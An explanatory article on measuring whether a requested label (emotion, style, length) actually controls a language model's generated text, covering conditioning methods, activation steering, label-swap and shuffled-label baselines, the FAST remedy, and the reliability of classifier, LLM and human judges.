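# Testing whether a label controls generated text, including labels that are rare in the training data

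## What it means for a label to control generated text

Controllable text generation is the branch of natural language processing in which programs write text that meets a condition, such as a reply that sounds angry or a review that mentions the price. The program is usually a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by choosing one token after another. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, separates content control, or hard control, from attribute control, or soft control. According to *An Overview on Controllable Text Generation via Variational Auto-Encoders* (Tu and Li, 2022), a hard constraint concerns specific words or structures, so a simple check can show whether the text meets it. A soft constraint concerns something like topic or style,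 so a person or a program has to judge whether the text meets it.

An attribute-conditioned generator is a system that writes a text y from an input x and a label c, where the label names a property the text should have. Formally it is a probability distribution over texts, built up token by token:

p(y | x, c) = p(y₁ | x, c) · p(y₂ | y₁, x, c) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x, c) · …

The label c appears in every factor, so it can influence every token. The formula does not require this influence, because it also holds for a label-blind generator, whose output does not depend on c.

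Here is an invented example, with the input "The landlord is selling the building and we have to move by March."

| Label | Reply |
|---|---|
| Anger | He knew this in the summer and still let you sign for another year. Outrageous. |
| Sadness | Oh no. You had only just got the garden going. I'm so sorry. |
| Surprise | Wait, selling? By March? Didn't he buy the place last spring? |

A generator unaffected by the label would draw all three replies from the same distribution. The replies might still differ because sampling is random, but the labels would not cause the differences.

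### How the label reaches the generator

One way to give a model a label is as a learned embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. The system in *MojiTalk* (Zhou and Wang, 2017) replied to tweets, using one of 64 emoji as the label for each reply. It joined the emoji's embedding to the encoded tweet and fed both to the decoder, the part of the network that writes the reply.

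A control code is a token placed before the text. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) took its codes from structure already in the data, such as the website a text came from. After training, the model continued the opening "A knife" as a horror scene under one code and as a product review under another.

Models that follow instructions can be given the label in plain words. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instructed their models to "Always reply in anger", replacing "anger" with other emotions as needed. The prompt can also include examples. In *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (2026), the most effective prompt contained one human-written example per target emotion.

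Classifier guidance steers a language model's output during generation without changing the model's weights. By Bayes' rule, p(y | c) ∝ p(c | y) · p(y), so a text y is a good candidate for having attribute c if the language model gives the text a high probability and a classifier gives the attribute a high probability in that text. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri et al., 2019) adjusts the model's stored activations at each step in the direction that raises the classifier's score. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) reweights each candidate token by the expected probability that the finished text will have the attribute.

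The label can also be a vector added to the model's internal activations, a technique known as steering. Wang and colleagues instructed a model to respond to the same situations with each of six emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all six to get a direction v for that emotion. They then removed the instruction and, in ten successive layers, changed the activation h at the last input token to h + 8 · RMS(h) · v, where RMS(h) is the typical size of the activation's entries.

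### Three questions behind one accuracy figure

Papers usually report accuracy, the share of outputs that an evaluator judges to show the requested attribute. The evaluator can be a classifier, a language model or a person. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used a classifier to sort sentences written from the same cue word, with and without steering, into six emotions and a neutral class. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether the style of each reply matched the target, and checked its judgments by hand.

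From here on, control success means the share of outputs that careful human readers would judge to show the requested attribute. An evaluator's figure is only an estimate of that share and is affected by the evaluator's errors. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, call their estimate control effectiveness and average it over three classifiers. When they evaluated 12 systems using the same data and evaluators, most of the results that differed from the published ones were worse.

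Even a perfect evaluator would leave a difficulty, because a single accuracy merges three questions:

1. Does the output change when only the label changes?
2. Does it change toward the requested attribute?
3. Does it do so for each label?

Responsiveness measures how far the distribution p(y | x, c) moves, in any direction, when the label c changes and x stays fixed. A generator that ignores the label has zero responsiveness, but its accuracy can still be above zero. For example, if it always writes sad replies and the test requests six emotions equally often, it is right one time in six.

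A label can have a strong effect on the output but in the wrong direction. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a separate input channel for features of the coming text, and added a component that translates a one-sentence description into those features. When the description asked the model to avoid a concept, the output moved more strongly toward it, apparently because the component captured the concept but not the negation.

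*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) is a less clear case. The target was the emotion of the user's message. Prompting two small models to be emotional made them reply sadly to more of the sad messages, but also to many that weren't sad, so a smaller share of their sad replies were appropriate.

The results of Wang and colleagues are an especially clear example of a generator that moves in the right direction on average but fails on particular labels. They tested two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with written instructions and with steering. The figures are percentages of replies judged to match the target emotion, and the last column is the unweighted mean of the six.

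| Model and method | Anger | Sadness | Happiness | Fear | Surprise | Disgust | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| Llama, steering | 93.3 | 96.0 | 99.6 | 96.9 | 67.7 | 93.8 | 91.2 |
| Qwen, instruction | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.8 | 93.5 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
| Qwen, steering | 0.6 | 4.9 | 93.3 | 0.0 | 92.6 | 3.7 | 32.5 |

The two middle rows have nearly the same mean, but in one every emotion succeeds at least 87% of the time, while in the other surprise fails in about a third of cases. The labels differ even more in the bottom row, where two work and four hardly work at all. Its mean of 32.5% could be misread as weak control for all six.

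Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes Qwen resist direct steering of its activations toward negative emotions. They may be right, but the same model readily wrote angry replies when told to, and a different internal intervention reached 100% for disgust but 18.3% for anger. A steering method that suits one model better than the other could also explain much of this pattern. Under either explanation, control depends on both the model and how the label is supplied, so a good score for one method does not carry over to another.

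Labels can also differ in how much fluency the text loses when steering succeeds. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know the target agreed that steering between joy and anger shifted the tone as intended. The joyful text stayed fluent, but the angry text was largely garbled profanity.

### Diversity is a separate quantity

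Papers on controlled generation often report diversity beside accuracy, and readers can easily mistake one for a sign of the other. The usual measure of diversity is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-word sequences. For n = 1, this is the type-token ratio. The phrase "so sad, so very sad" has 3 different words among 5, so distinct-1 is 3/5 = 0.6. Its 4 pairs of adjacent words are all different, so distinct-2 is 4/4 = 1.

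Both figures fall as the amount of text grows because common words repeat, so values from collections of different sizes are not comparable. Zhou and Wang measured a type-token ratio of only 0.0353 for the human-written replies in their data.

These formulas do not include the label c. Ruan and Ling (2021), in *Emotion-Regularized Conditional Variational Autoencoder for Emotional Response Generation*, compared several generators of emotional replies in Chinese. One baseline reached 94.4% emotion accuracy with a distinct-2 of 0.054. Another had a lower accuracy, 84.3%, but its distinct-2 was 0.421, nearly eight times as high.

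### Why some labels are rare

An experimenter can build a balanced set of labels, as Wang and colleagues did by having every situation answered under all six emotions. Labels in natural data are unbalanced. People use some emojis far more often than others, and codes taken from the source of a text are uneven because Wikipedia is much larger than any single discussion forum.

Ruan and Ling used about 1.7 million pairs of posts and replies from the social network Weibo. Their classifier labelled 42.11% of the replies as "other", 24.30% as liking, 2.34% as anger and 1.18% as fear. These shares are approximate because the classifier was right on only 68% of hand-labelled sentences. A generator that wrote an "other" reply every time would match 42% of the labels in such data.

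A rare label is one with few examples in the data used to train the generator, the evaluator or both. "Few" is relative, since 1.18% of this collection is still about 20,000 replies. Rarity alone does not determine how well a label controls the text. The more diverse of the two baselines expressed fear in 85.9% of the cases where fear was the label, but anger in only 51.7% of the cases where anger was, although anger had twice as many examples.

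### Why training can leave a label ignored

A generator trained on labelled text has a single aim, which is to assign high probability to the texts in its training data. It will use the label only so far as the label helps with that, and Castillo and colleagues work out how much help there is to be had. In the notation used here, a generator that ignores the label can at best reduce its average loss per text to H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the text that remains once the input is known. One that uses the label can get down to H(Y | X, C). The difference is the conditional mutual information

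I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C),

and this is all that a label-blind generator forgoes.

The difference cannot exceed H(C | X), the uncertainty about the label given the input. Suppose that 95% of the replies to a certain kind of message are sad and 5% are angry. Knowing the label can then reduce the loss by at most 0.29 bits per reply, or about 0.014 bits per token in a reply of 20 tokens. If six emotions were equally likely, the maximum would be 2.58 bits per reply, nine times as much. If the input fully determined the label, the reduction would be zero, and training would not teach the generator to use the label. Rare labels also have less influence on training because the loss is averaged over the training data, and a label on 1% of the texts affects only about 1% of the terms in that average.

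Based on this reasoning, Castillo and colleagues tried to fix the problem by splicing together segments from different training documents, so that the preceding text predicted less about what came next. In a comparison of models with 400 million parameters, splicing raised steerability by 12.2% at the highest strength without changing fluency. But it seemed to make steering worse in their comparison models without the separate channel, so the results give the theory limited support.

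A strong decoder adds to the problem. During training, it sees the correct earlier words when it predicts each next one, and those words soon reveal the label. After "Oh no, I'm so sorry", for example, the decoder can predict the rest of a sad reply without the label. The label therefore helps mainly with the first few tokens.

A similar failure occurs in variational autoencoders, which also feed the decoder a latent variable, a random vector meant to summarise the text. Zhou and Wang warn that the decoder may learn to model the data on its own and ignore the latent variable. Tu and Li add that the problem gets worse when the decoder also receives the label directly. Here the decoder ignores the latent variable rather than the label, but the cause is the same, since the decoder can do well without that input.

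Ruan and Ling responded by removing the direct connection from the label to the decoder, so that the label reaches the decoder only through the latent variable. Training also requires that the label be recoverable from that variable. Accuracy rose from 84.3% to 97.9%, but the classifier that scored the replies had also helped to pick them from several candidates.

Control can fail even when the training metrics look healthy. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied models that write reviews to a requested sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense, all passed to the generator as a short numerical code. One way to obtain the code is to search for values that the model's built-in classifiers assign to the requested labels. The search found such values, and the training metrics stayed healthy to the end, but the generated reviews scored between 41.5% and 46.9%, where chance is about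 42.5%.

The generators still responded to the code. Codes estimated from the average training review with the same labels brought the same four models to between 55.2% and 76.1% accuracy on a combination of attributes absent from their training data. The codes found by search lay three to seven times farther from the training codes than the ones that worked, and they produced repetitive loops or text unrelated to reviews. Chance-level accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the label had no effect on the output or changed it into something useless.

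## Generating the test outputs: same input, every label

A reply depends on both the label and the message it answers, so the success rate alone doesn't show which of the two produced the requested attribute. The label-swap test separates their effects by generating a reply to the same message under every label and comparing the results. Only the label changes, so any difference between the replies comes from the label or from random variation.

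*A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation* (Hu and Li, 2022) distinguishes two distributions in causal terms. The first, p(y | c), covers texts that happen to carry label c, so it also reflects whatever tends to occur with that label. For example, a restaurant's popularity can influence both the sentiment of a review and its other contents. The second, p(y | do(c)), covers the texts that result when someone sets the label to c regardless of such factors. In a label-swap test, the experimenter sets the label and pairs every input with every label, including pairs that are rare in natural data.

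### Inputs, samples and settings

The inputs should be new to the generator and shouldn't name the attribute. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 160 neutral everyday scenarios and continue each with a positive, a neutral and a negative outcome, for 480 inputs. Their prompt ruled out words such as "happy" and "sad". They used one set of this kind to find the emotion directions and a second set of the same size to test them. With natural inputs, it helps to draw some from each matched label (the label of the original human-written output), so that the test includes messages that usually lead to a rare label.

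The generator should also write the whole output itself. Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue*, trained chatbots to reply in any of 217 styles, such as "curious" or "sympathetic". One chatbot matched the requested style in 11.7% of its replies when it wrote them from the first word, but in only 7.1% in a separate comparison where the first few words came from a human reply in an unrelated style. Smith and colleagues identify the human-written openings as the main difference between the two settings.

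Next, the generator produces S outputs for each of the N inputs under each of the K labels, for a total of N × K × S. Wang and colleagues needed 480 × 6 × 1 = 2,880 replies for each method, and Zhou and Wang generated outputs under all 64 of their emojis. The total grows quickly with K. Smith and colleagues produced about 21,500 replies, roughly 100 per style, but using all 217 styles for every conversation would have taken that many replies for just 99 conversations. Assigning labels to inputs at random is a reasonable compromise. It estimates the same average success, but doesn't show how the output for a single input changes with the label.

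If the generator chooses its words at random, one output for each pair of input and label is too few. Suppose it replies angrily half the time whatever the label. With one output under "anger" and one under "sadness", about a quarter of inputs will get an angry reply only under "anger", which looks like perfect control. With ten outputs under each label, a split that clean would happen for about one input in a million.

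Greedy decoding avoids random draws by always taking the most probable next token. Wang and colleagues used it, so they needed only one reply per pair, but this shows only one of the replies the model could give. Greedy decoding is also not perfectly repeatable in practice. In *Taming CATS*, Hubarava and Gao (2026) fine-tuned language models to simplify text to a requested reading level, and ran each model three to five times even with greedy decoding.

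The decoding method can change the score as much as the control method does. *FAST* (Chai, Pryzant and colleagues, 2022) tested a generator that wrote sentences of a requested type for reviews of scientific papers. The requested type appeared about 70% of the time with greedy decoding and 76.5% with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in play. Adding the classifier guidance of Dathathri and colleagues to greedy decoding raised the rate from about 70% to 74.7%. Comparing the guided result with the beam search result would wrongly suggest that guidance lowered the score.

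All labels and baselines need the same decoding settings, and the experimenter should record the random seeds. Reusing a seed across labels helps show whether the label has any effect, because a generator whose probabilities don't depend on the label will write identical text under every label. Refusals and truncated outputs should count as failures. Otherwise, a generator that refuses most requests for anger would be scored only on the requests it answered.

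Outputs from the same input tend to be similar, so the uncertainty of the result depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of outputs. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a study of whether language models can report what influenced their answers, accounts for this by bootstrapping over questions. It recomputes each result many times on questions drawn at random from the original set and takes a 95% interval from the spread of those results.

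### No-label and shuffled-label runs

In a no-label run, the generator receives the same inputs without the label. This run measures how often each attribute appears unrequested, and the rate can be surprisingly high. In *UNSPECIFIC*, Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 Mini write news articles from a bare description of the task, then checked them against constraints the model had never seen. The articles satisfied 20–30% of the constraints taken from a single existing article, and 50–60% of those shared by two similar articles.

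Llama-3 8B satisfied 57.9% of the two-article constraints when they were in its prompt. The no-label figure suggests that this score overstates how much the constraints controlled the output, because the model would have met many of them without seeing them. The comparison is rough, since the two figures come from different models. When Sharma and colleagues replaced the constraints that GPT-4.1 Mini had met by accident with harder ones, Llama's score fell to 38.1% and GPT-5 Mini's fell from 95.1% to 78.2%.

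A no-label run can use the same generator with its label removed or another generator trained without labels. Smith and colleagues did both. When they requested all styles equally often, their best generator's output matched the requested style 14.0% of the time with labels and 0.4% without. The generator trained without labels matched 0.5% of the time, about the 1 in 217 expected by chance. People who chatted with the bots and then guessed the style from five options were right 41.3% of the time for the best generator and 14.2% for the one trained without labels.

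An older comparison doesn't require generating any text. In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) trained models on film-review sentences, each with six labels. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the actual text. Perplexity was 24.4 without labels and 23.3 with the correct ones. Replacing one label with its opposite raised it to between 24.3 and 27.5, with the smallest rise for sentiment. The labels therefore affected the model's predictions, but perplexity doesn't measure whether generated sentences have the requested attributes.

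Removing a label also changes the length and form of the input, which might affect the output. A shuffled-label run keeps the form by training a second generator on the same data after randomly reassigning the labels among the examples. Each example still has a label in the usual place, but the label is unrelated to the text, so using it doesn't help the generator predict the text. *Did the Model Use That?* includes a control of this kind, in which each training example receives the target statement of another randomly chosen example. The model learns the format of a statement about influences without learning which statements are true.

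Most users of an instruction-following model can't retrain it, but they can shuffle the requested labels when scoring. For each input, they randomly reassign these labels among the outputs and score the outputs again. Repeating this a thousand times shows how high the score gets when the requests and outputs are unrelated.

### What a label-blind generator scores

The score of a label-blind generator under a full swap follows from a short calculation. Let q(c | x) be the probability that the evaluator detects label c in an output written from input x. For a label-blind generator, this probability is the same whichever label the experimenter requests. If the evaluator always picks exactly one of the K labels, the K probabilities add up to 1. Each label is the requested one equally often, so the expected success on input x is

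(1/K) · [q(1 | x) + q(2 | x) + … + q(K | x)] = 1/K.

This holds for every input and therefore for the whole test. The chance score of 1/K is 16.7% for six emotions and 1.6% for 64 emojis. The label frequencies in the training data don't affect it. The evaluator's errors don't affect it either, because even an evaluator that called every text sad would be right once in every K requests.

The 1/K result depends on the evaluator picking exactly one label. If it can answer "none of these", a label-blind generator may score below 1/K. If the judge considers only whether the text fits the requested label, as in the study by Wang and colleagues, the generator may score above 1/K. For example, a reply that such a judge would accept as both angry and disgusted succeeds under two labels out of six. The baseline for such a judge has to be measured by asking it about each no-label output once for every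 label.

Tests with matched labels have a different baseline. The requested label is now c with probability p(c | x), so the expected success of a label-blind generator on input x is

p(1 | x) · q(1 | x) + p(2 | x) · q(2 | x) + … + p(K | x) · q(K | x).

With an accurate evaluator, a label-blind generator scores highest when it always writes text that fits the most likely label for the input. Its score can then equal the accuracy of the best possible prediction of the label from the input. In the earlier example where 95% of the replies were sad, always replying sadly would score 95%.

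Drawing the test labels at random in proportion to their frequency, regardless of the input, removes only part of the problem. When Smith and colleagues drew styles this way, the score of the generator trained without labels rose from 0.5% to 1.4%. Their best generator's score rose from 14.0% to 27.8%, only because the test contained more of the common styles.

Recent chat models would also do well on some matched tests without receiving a label. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B replied to messages with no system prompt. Another model sorted the replies into six emotions and a neutral class, and 58.6% of Qwen's replies and 56.4% of Llama's fell in the same class as the user's message. A test that used each message's class as the requested label would give the models these scores. Under a full swap, which requests all seven classes for every message, the same replies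 would average 14.3%.

Some evaluations still use matched labels. Hubarava and Gao took the value requested for each text from its human-written simplification. In three of their four collections, the simplified sentences are almost as long as the originals, so a model that ignored the requested length and kept the original length would make only small errors.

### Headlines, meta-reviews and search ads

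Chai and colleagues measured this problem in trained generators in 2022. Their main example was a system that wrote news headlines from articles, given a code for "short" or "long", with the boundary at 55 characters. A classifier that saw only the article predicted the length of the original headline correctly 73% of the time on new articles. Always answering "long" would have been right 64% of the time. Longer articles tended to have longer headlines, though the correlation was weak (0.1). Some words were also associated with headline length, such as "petfinder" with short headlines and "usa today" with long ones.

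They then fine-tuned BART-base, a small language model, to write headlines with these codes, and generated both a short and a long headline for each test article. The headline had the requested length 89.6% of the time when the code matched the original headline and 64.1% when it did not. They found the same pattern in two other tasks. One was writing the next sentence of a meta-review, which sums up the reviews of a scientific paper, with a code for the sentence's purpose, such as "strength" or "weakness". The other was writing search advertisements with a code for the selling point, such as "price". All figures in the table are percentages.

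| Task | Number of labels | Label predicted from input | Share of commonest label | Success, matched | Success, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 2 | 73 | 64 | 89.6 | 64.1 |
| Meta-reviews | 9 | 33 | 13 | 90 | 75 |
| Search ads | 9 | 36 | 23 | 76 | 65 |

Assuming that each article received both codes, with one headline per code, and that counting characters identifies the length without error, the mean success rate for the headlines works out to (89.6 + 64.1)/2 = 76.9%. A generator that ignored the label would average 50%. If it chose the length as accurately as the classifier did, it would succeed in 73% of the matched cases and 27% of the swapped ones.

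The two percentages also limit how often both headlines for an article were right. That share is at most 64.1%, the lower of the two, and at least 89.6 + 64.1 − 100 = 53.7%, because otherwise more than 100% of the articles would have at least one correct headline. A generator that ignores the label and always writes the same headline for an article would never get both right. One that ignores the label but samples at random, writing a long headline with probability q, would get both right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. The code therefore clearly had an effect, but for at least 35.9% of the articles the generator got at least one of the two lengths wrong.

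With nine labels, only one request in nine is matched. The mean for the meta-reviews is (90 + 8 × 75)/9 = 76.7%, which is close to the swapped figure of 75% and hides the higher success rate on matched labels. An evaluation should therefore report the matched and swapped success rates as well as the mean.

### Two remedies and what they show about the cause

Chai and colleagues attribute the gap to the correlation between input and label in the training data, which leads the generator to rely on the input as well as the code. They tried two ways of breaking the correlation.

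The first was inverse-propensity resampling. A classifier estimates the probability p of each training example's label given its input, and the example gets a weight of 1/p in the new training set. Suppose articles of a certain kind have short headlines 20% of the time. Those with short headlines get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and the rest get 1/0.8 = 1.25. Out of 100 such articles, the 20 with short headlines have a total weight of 100, and so do the 80 with long ones.

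The second remedy, feedback aware self-training or FAST, adds new examples:

1. Train a generator in the usual way.
2. Use it to generate from each training input under every code except the matched one.
3. Discard the outputs that lack the requested attribute, according to a classifier or, for headlines, the character count.
4. Add the rest to the original data and train again.

Step 3 removed 38% of the new headlines, 25% of the meta-review sentences and 40% of the ads. The next table gives the results in percent. "Predictability" is how often a classifier correctly predicted the label from the input in the training set, and control accuracy is averaged over all codes. The headline test used articles for which college students had written both short and long headlines, so both lengths were feasible.

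| Task | Measure | Original data | Resampling | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | Predictability | 80 | 52 | 59 |
| Headlines | Control accuracy | 78.0 | 79.0 | 82.5 |
| Meta-reviews | Predictability | 60 | 18 | 15 |
| Meta-reviews | Control accuracy | 76.5 | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| Search ads | Predictability | 45 | 11 | 24 |
| Search ads | Control accuracy | 68.1 | 70.1 | 80.5 |

FAST improved control on all three tasks, by 4.5 to 12.4 percentage points. For the meta-reviews and ads, part of the gain could be an artefact, because the same classifier filtered the new examples and scored the results. But most of the gain remained when Chai and colleagues filtered with a weaker classifier and scored with the original one. Human judges also found the requested selling point in more of the ads (58.4% compared with 52.1%).

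FAST's success is weaker evidence for the diagnosis than it seems. Resampling is a cleaner test because it changes how often inputs and labels occur together without adding new text. It removed nearly all the predictability from the headlines and ads, yet control improved by only one or two points. On the meta-reviews, average control fell, but results varied too much between runs to show a real decline. Resampling also repeats some examples many times, which may itself do harm. When Chai and colleagues drew 10,000 headlines without repetition, resampling raised control from 71.9% to 74.2%.

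FAST breaks the correlation, but it also adds many examples in which the output follows the code. These examples matter a great deal, since control of headline length dropped to 73% without the filter in step 3, below the untreated generator's 78%. Another method left the training data unchanged and, during generation, favoured words that were more probable under the requested code than under the others. It reached 82.7% on headlines, as good as FAST. The correlations probably contribute to the gap, but FAST would also help generators that follow the code too weakly for other reasons.

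### When a swap makes little sense

Some pairs of input and label are unnatural. A joyful reply to news of a death would count as a success in a label-swap test, although most people would call it bad. *Incongruent Positivity* (2025) examines dismissive or unrealistically cheerful replies to people in distress, which both humans and language models sometimes give. Unnatural pairs can also lead to falsehoods. Chai and colleagues point out that a generator can't truthfully write about the authors' rebuttal if the input doesn't mention one.

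Low success on swapped labels may therefore reflect a poor fit between label and input. Reporting success separately for different kinds of label-input pairs can help show whether it does. Wang and colleagues reported such figures for Qwen2.5-7B when they amplified the neurons and attention heads associated with each emotion. Each cell is the percentage of 160 replies that matched the target.

| Target emotion | Positive event | Neutral event | Negative event |
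|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 7.5 | 8.1 | 39.4 |
| Sadness | 31.9 | 42.5 | 95.6 |
| Happiness | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Fear | 31.9 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Surprise | 100.0 | 97.5 | 86.9 |
| Disgust | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Sadness succeeded only 56.7% of the time on average, but almost always after a negative event. Happiness shows the reverse pattern. A poor fit between label and event can't fully explain the results for anger, which mostly failed even when the event was bad. Disgust succeeded across all events, including good news, so the model can sometimes express an emotion that doesn't fit the event.

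The poor fit between event and emotion hardly affected Llama-3.2-3B when it was given a written instruction. Of its 2,880 replies in the test, 800 paired a positive event with anger, sadness, fear or disgust, or a negative event with happiness. The published success rates imply 12 failures for happiness and 6 for the other four emotions together. Even if all 18 failures were among those 800 replies, the model succeeded on at least 97% of them. The gap that Chai and colleagues found in 2022 is therefore not inevitable in newer models. But the judge was told to rate tone and ignore whether the content was positive or negative, so the figure doesn't show that the replies made sense.

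It is best to keep all the pairs and mark each as feasible or infeasible before generating anything, because it would be tempting afterwards to call the failures infeasible. Several people should mark the pairs from the input and the label alone, since opinions will differ. *Incongruent Positivity* describes judgments of emotional misfit in high-stress situations as subjective and dependent on context.

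Evaluators can then compare results for matched, feasible swapped and infeasible swapped pairs. For the infeasible pairs, it is worth recording what the generator did instead, such as refusing, choosing a milder emotion or inventing a fact.

Leaving out the infeasible pairs also raises the baseline. If m of the K labels are feasible for an input, a label-blind generator that produces only those labels will average 1/m on them. Suppose the labels are six emotions, and only sadness, surprise and fear are feasible in a reply to a message about a death. A generator that always replies sadly then scores 1/3 on the feasible pairs, compared with 1/6 on all six.

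## Judging whether an output shows the requested attribute

People can rarely judge every test output carefully, so most experimenters use a trained classifier or a language model instead. They then need to know how much its mistakes distort the result.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labeled texts to predict attributes. It takes little compute to run and normally gives the same answer for the same text, but public emotion classifiers make many errors. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) measured the emotion of steered text with a classifier whose reported accuracy on six emotions was 66%.

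Classifiers can also do much worse on generated text than on human writing. In *Affective Natural Language Generation of Event Descriptions through Fine-grained Appraisal Conditions*, Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2023) trained generators to describe events that cause one of seven emotions, such as joy or guilt. They compared the requested emotion with the detected one using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false detections of each emotion, then averages over the emotions. On 30 human-written descriptions that earlier readers had agreed on, their classifier scored 0.97 and the majority vote of three readers scored 1. On the output of their basic generator, the classifier scored 0.44 and the readers 0.76.

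The classifier also gave a misleading comparison between generators. A second generator had learned from extra information about how people assess such events, including whether they feel responsible. Its macro-F1 was higher than the first generator's when the classifier judged the outputs (0.56 against 0.44), but slightly lower when readers did (0.74 against 0.76). Readers found the other five emotions easier to recognise, but this was outweighed by guilt and shame becoming much harder.

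Alsadhan (2026), in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, found that emotion classifiers trained on human text did poorly on text from six language models, and that classifiers trained on the models' text did poorly on human text. He takes this as a sign that the models express emotion differently from people. His prompts may have added to the gap, because they told the models not to name the emotion, a restriction the human writers didn't have.

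### Language models as judges

Language models can judge text without any task-specific training. Ke, Zhou and colleagues (2022) developed an early example, *CTRLEval*, because they worried that trained classifiers would overfit to their training data. It adds a phrase such as "It was ___" to a text and compares the probabilities a language model assigns to "good" and "bad" in the gap. Averaged over many such phrases, the scores correlated with human ratings at 0.29 for sentiment and 0.52 for topic, compared with 0.22 and 0.36 for a trained classifier.

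Newer models can judge a text by answering a question about it. Wang and colleagues asked a model whether a reply matched the target emotion. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) instead gave a GPT model a list of emotions and asked which one best described the response, without revealing the requested emotion.

Recent models are good judges of a few broad emotions. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on joy, sadness, anger and fear in ten collections of social-media posts in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*. The best three, which included OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, were given no training examples from these collections. On average, their macro-F1 was about 0.01 below that of classifiers trained on the same collection as the test posts, and 0.08 to 0.15 above that of classifiers trained on a different one. The second comparison is closer to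 the usual test of control, where nobody has a large labelled set of the generator's own outputs.

The trained classifiers had a large advantage only on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that originally had 27 emotion labels and a neutral one. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used all 28 labels. They asked GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two models with 8 billion parameters to label each of 2,000 comments 40 times. For each emotion, they correlated how often a model chose it for a comment with the share of human annotators who chose it.

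| Emotion | Correlation with people, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.63–0.76 |
| Love | 0.51–0.66 |
| Sadness | 0.35–0.39 |
| Anger | 0.30–0.36 |
| Disgust | 0.24–0.29 |
| Realization | 0.06–0.18 |
| Nervousness | 0.06–0.13 |

These correlations probably understate what a good judge can do with clear text. Inoshita and colleagues deliberately included many comments that people disagreed about, and only three to five people had labelled each one. The models were also far from the strongest available. Still, agreement was higher for emotions that people usually express with typical words, such as "thank" for gratitude, than for emotions a reader has to infer from context.

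Other studies find that some emotions are harder to judge than others. In *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026), models that rated the intensity of emotions in text scored lowest on disgust and surprise, even after fine-tuning. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) grouped the internal activations of seven language models by similarity. The clearest division was between positive and negative emotions, although simple classifiers could extract much finer distinctions from the same activations. A judge might therefore easily tell joy from anger but confuse anger with annoyance.

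Agreement between several language models is weak evidence that they are right. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) had three models and three people check whether passages expressed a given emotion. The models were unanimous 85.2% of the time and the people 62.6%. The models' majority verdict matched the people's only 58.1% of the time, and only 65.8% when all three models agreed. This weakens one argument in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026), which justifies using GPT-4o as a judge partly by citing its 0.773 correlation with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores, which is a better test.

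To measure control success, human labels also need to record what readers find in the text, which can differ from what the writer felt. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), no model exceeded 40% accuracy at predicting, without being given examples, the fine-grained emotions that writers said they had felt. Some of those errors may reflect emotions that the text didn't convey.

### Showing people the label or making them guess

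Human evaluators can rate how well an output fits the requested label, or they can guess the label without seeing it. Ke and colleagues gave raters the label and asked for a score from 1 to 5. Smith and colleagues had people guess a chatbot's style from five options.

Suppose a generator replies "I can't believe he did that" to every label in a test of six emotions. Readers who see the label might accept the reply as anger, sadness or surprise, so the generator would score 50%. Readers who have to choose one of the six emotions without seeing the label would be right only one time in six, the same as chance.

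When raters see the label, they judge whether the text is compatible with it. Their ratings may be too generous, because knowing the label encourages them to look for signs of it. Asking readers to guess the label is a stricter test, and a better test of control, because they must recover the label from the text alone.

A wrong guess doesn't always mean that control failed, because readers may choose "annoyed" for an angry reply. The score also depends on the options, since anger is easier to identify when the other options are joy and gratitude than when they are annoyance and disgust. Every evaluation should therefore report the options and how the experimenter chose them.

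As a compromise, Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger had readers rate how strongly the writer felt each of the seven emotions, without knowing which one the generator had received. Readers could therefore record more than one emotion in a text, including any that had not been requested. The method takes more time, though, and 64 ratings per reply would be too many for a test of emojis.

People also disagree with one another. In GoEmotions, all annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments. At least two people should judge each output independently, and the experimenter should decide in advance whether to settle disagreements by a vote or by discussion.

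### The bias of classify and count

The classify-and-count method estimates control success as the share of outputs on which a classifier agrees with the requested label. This estimate is biased even when the classifier is fairly good.

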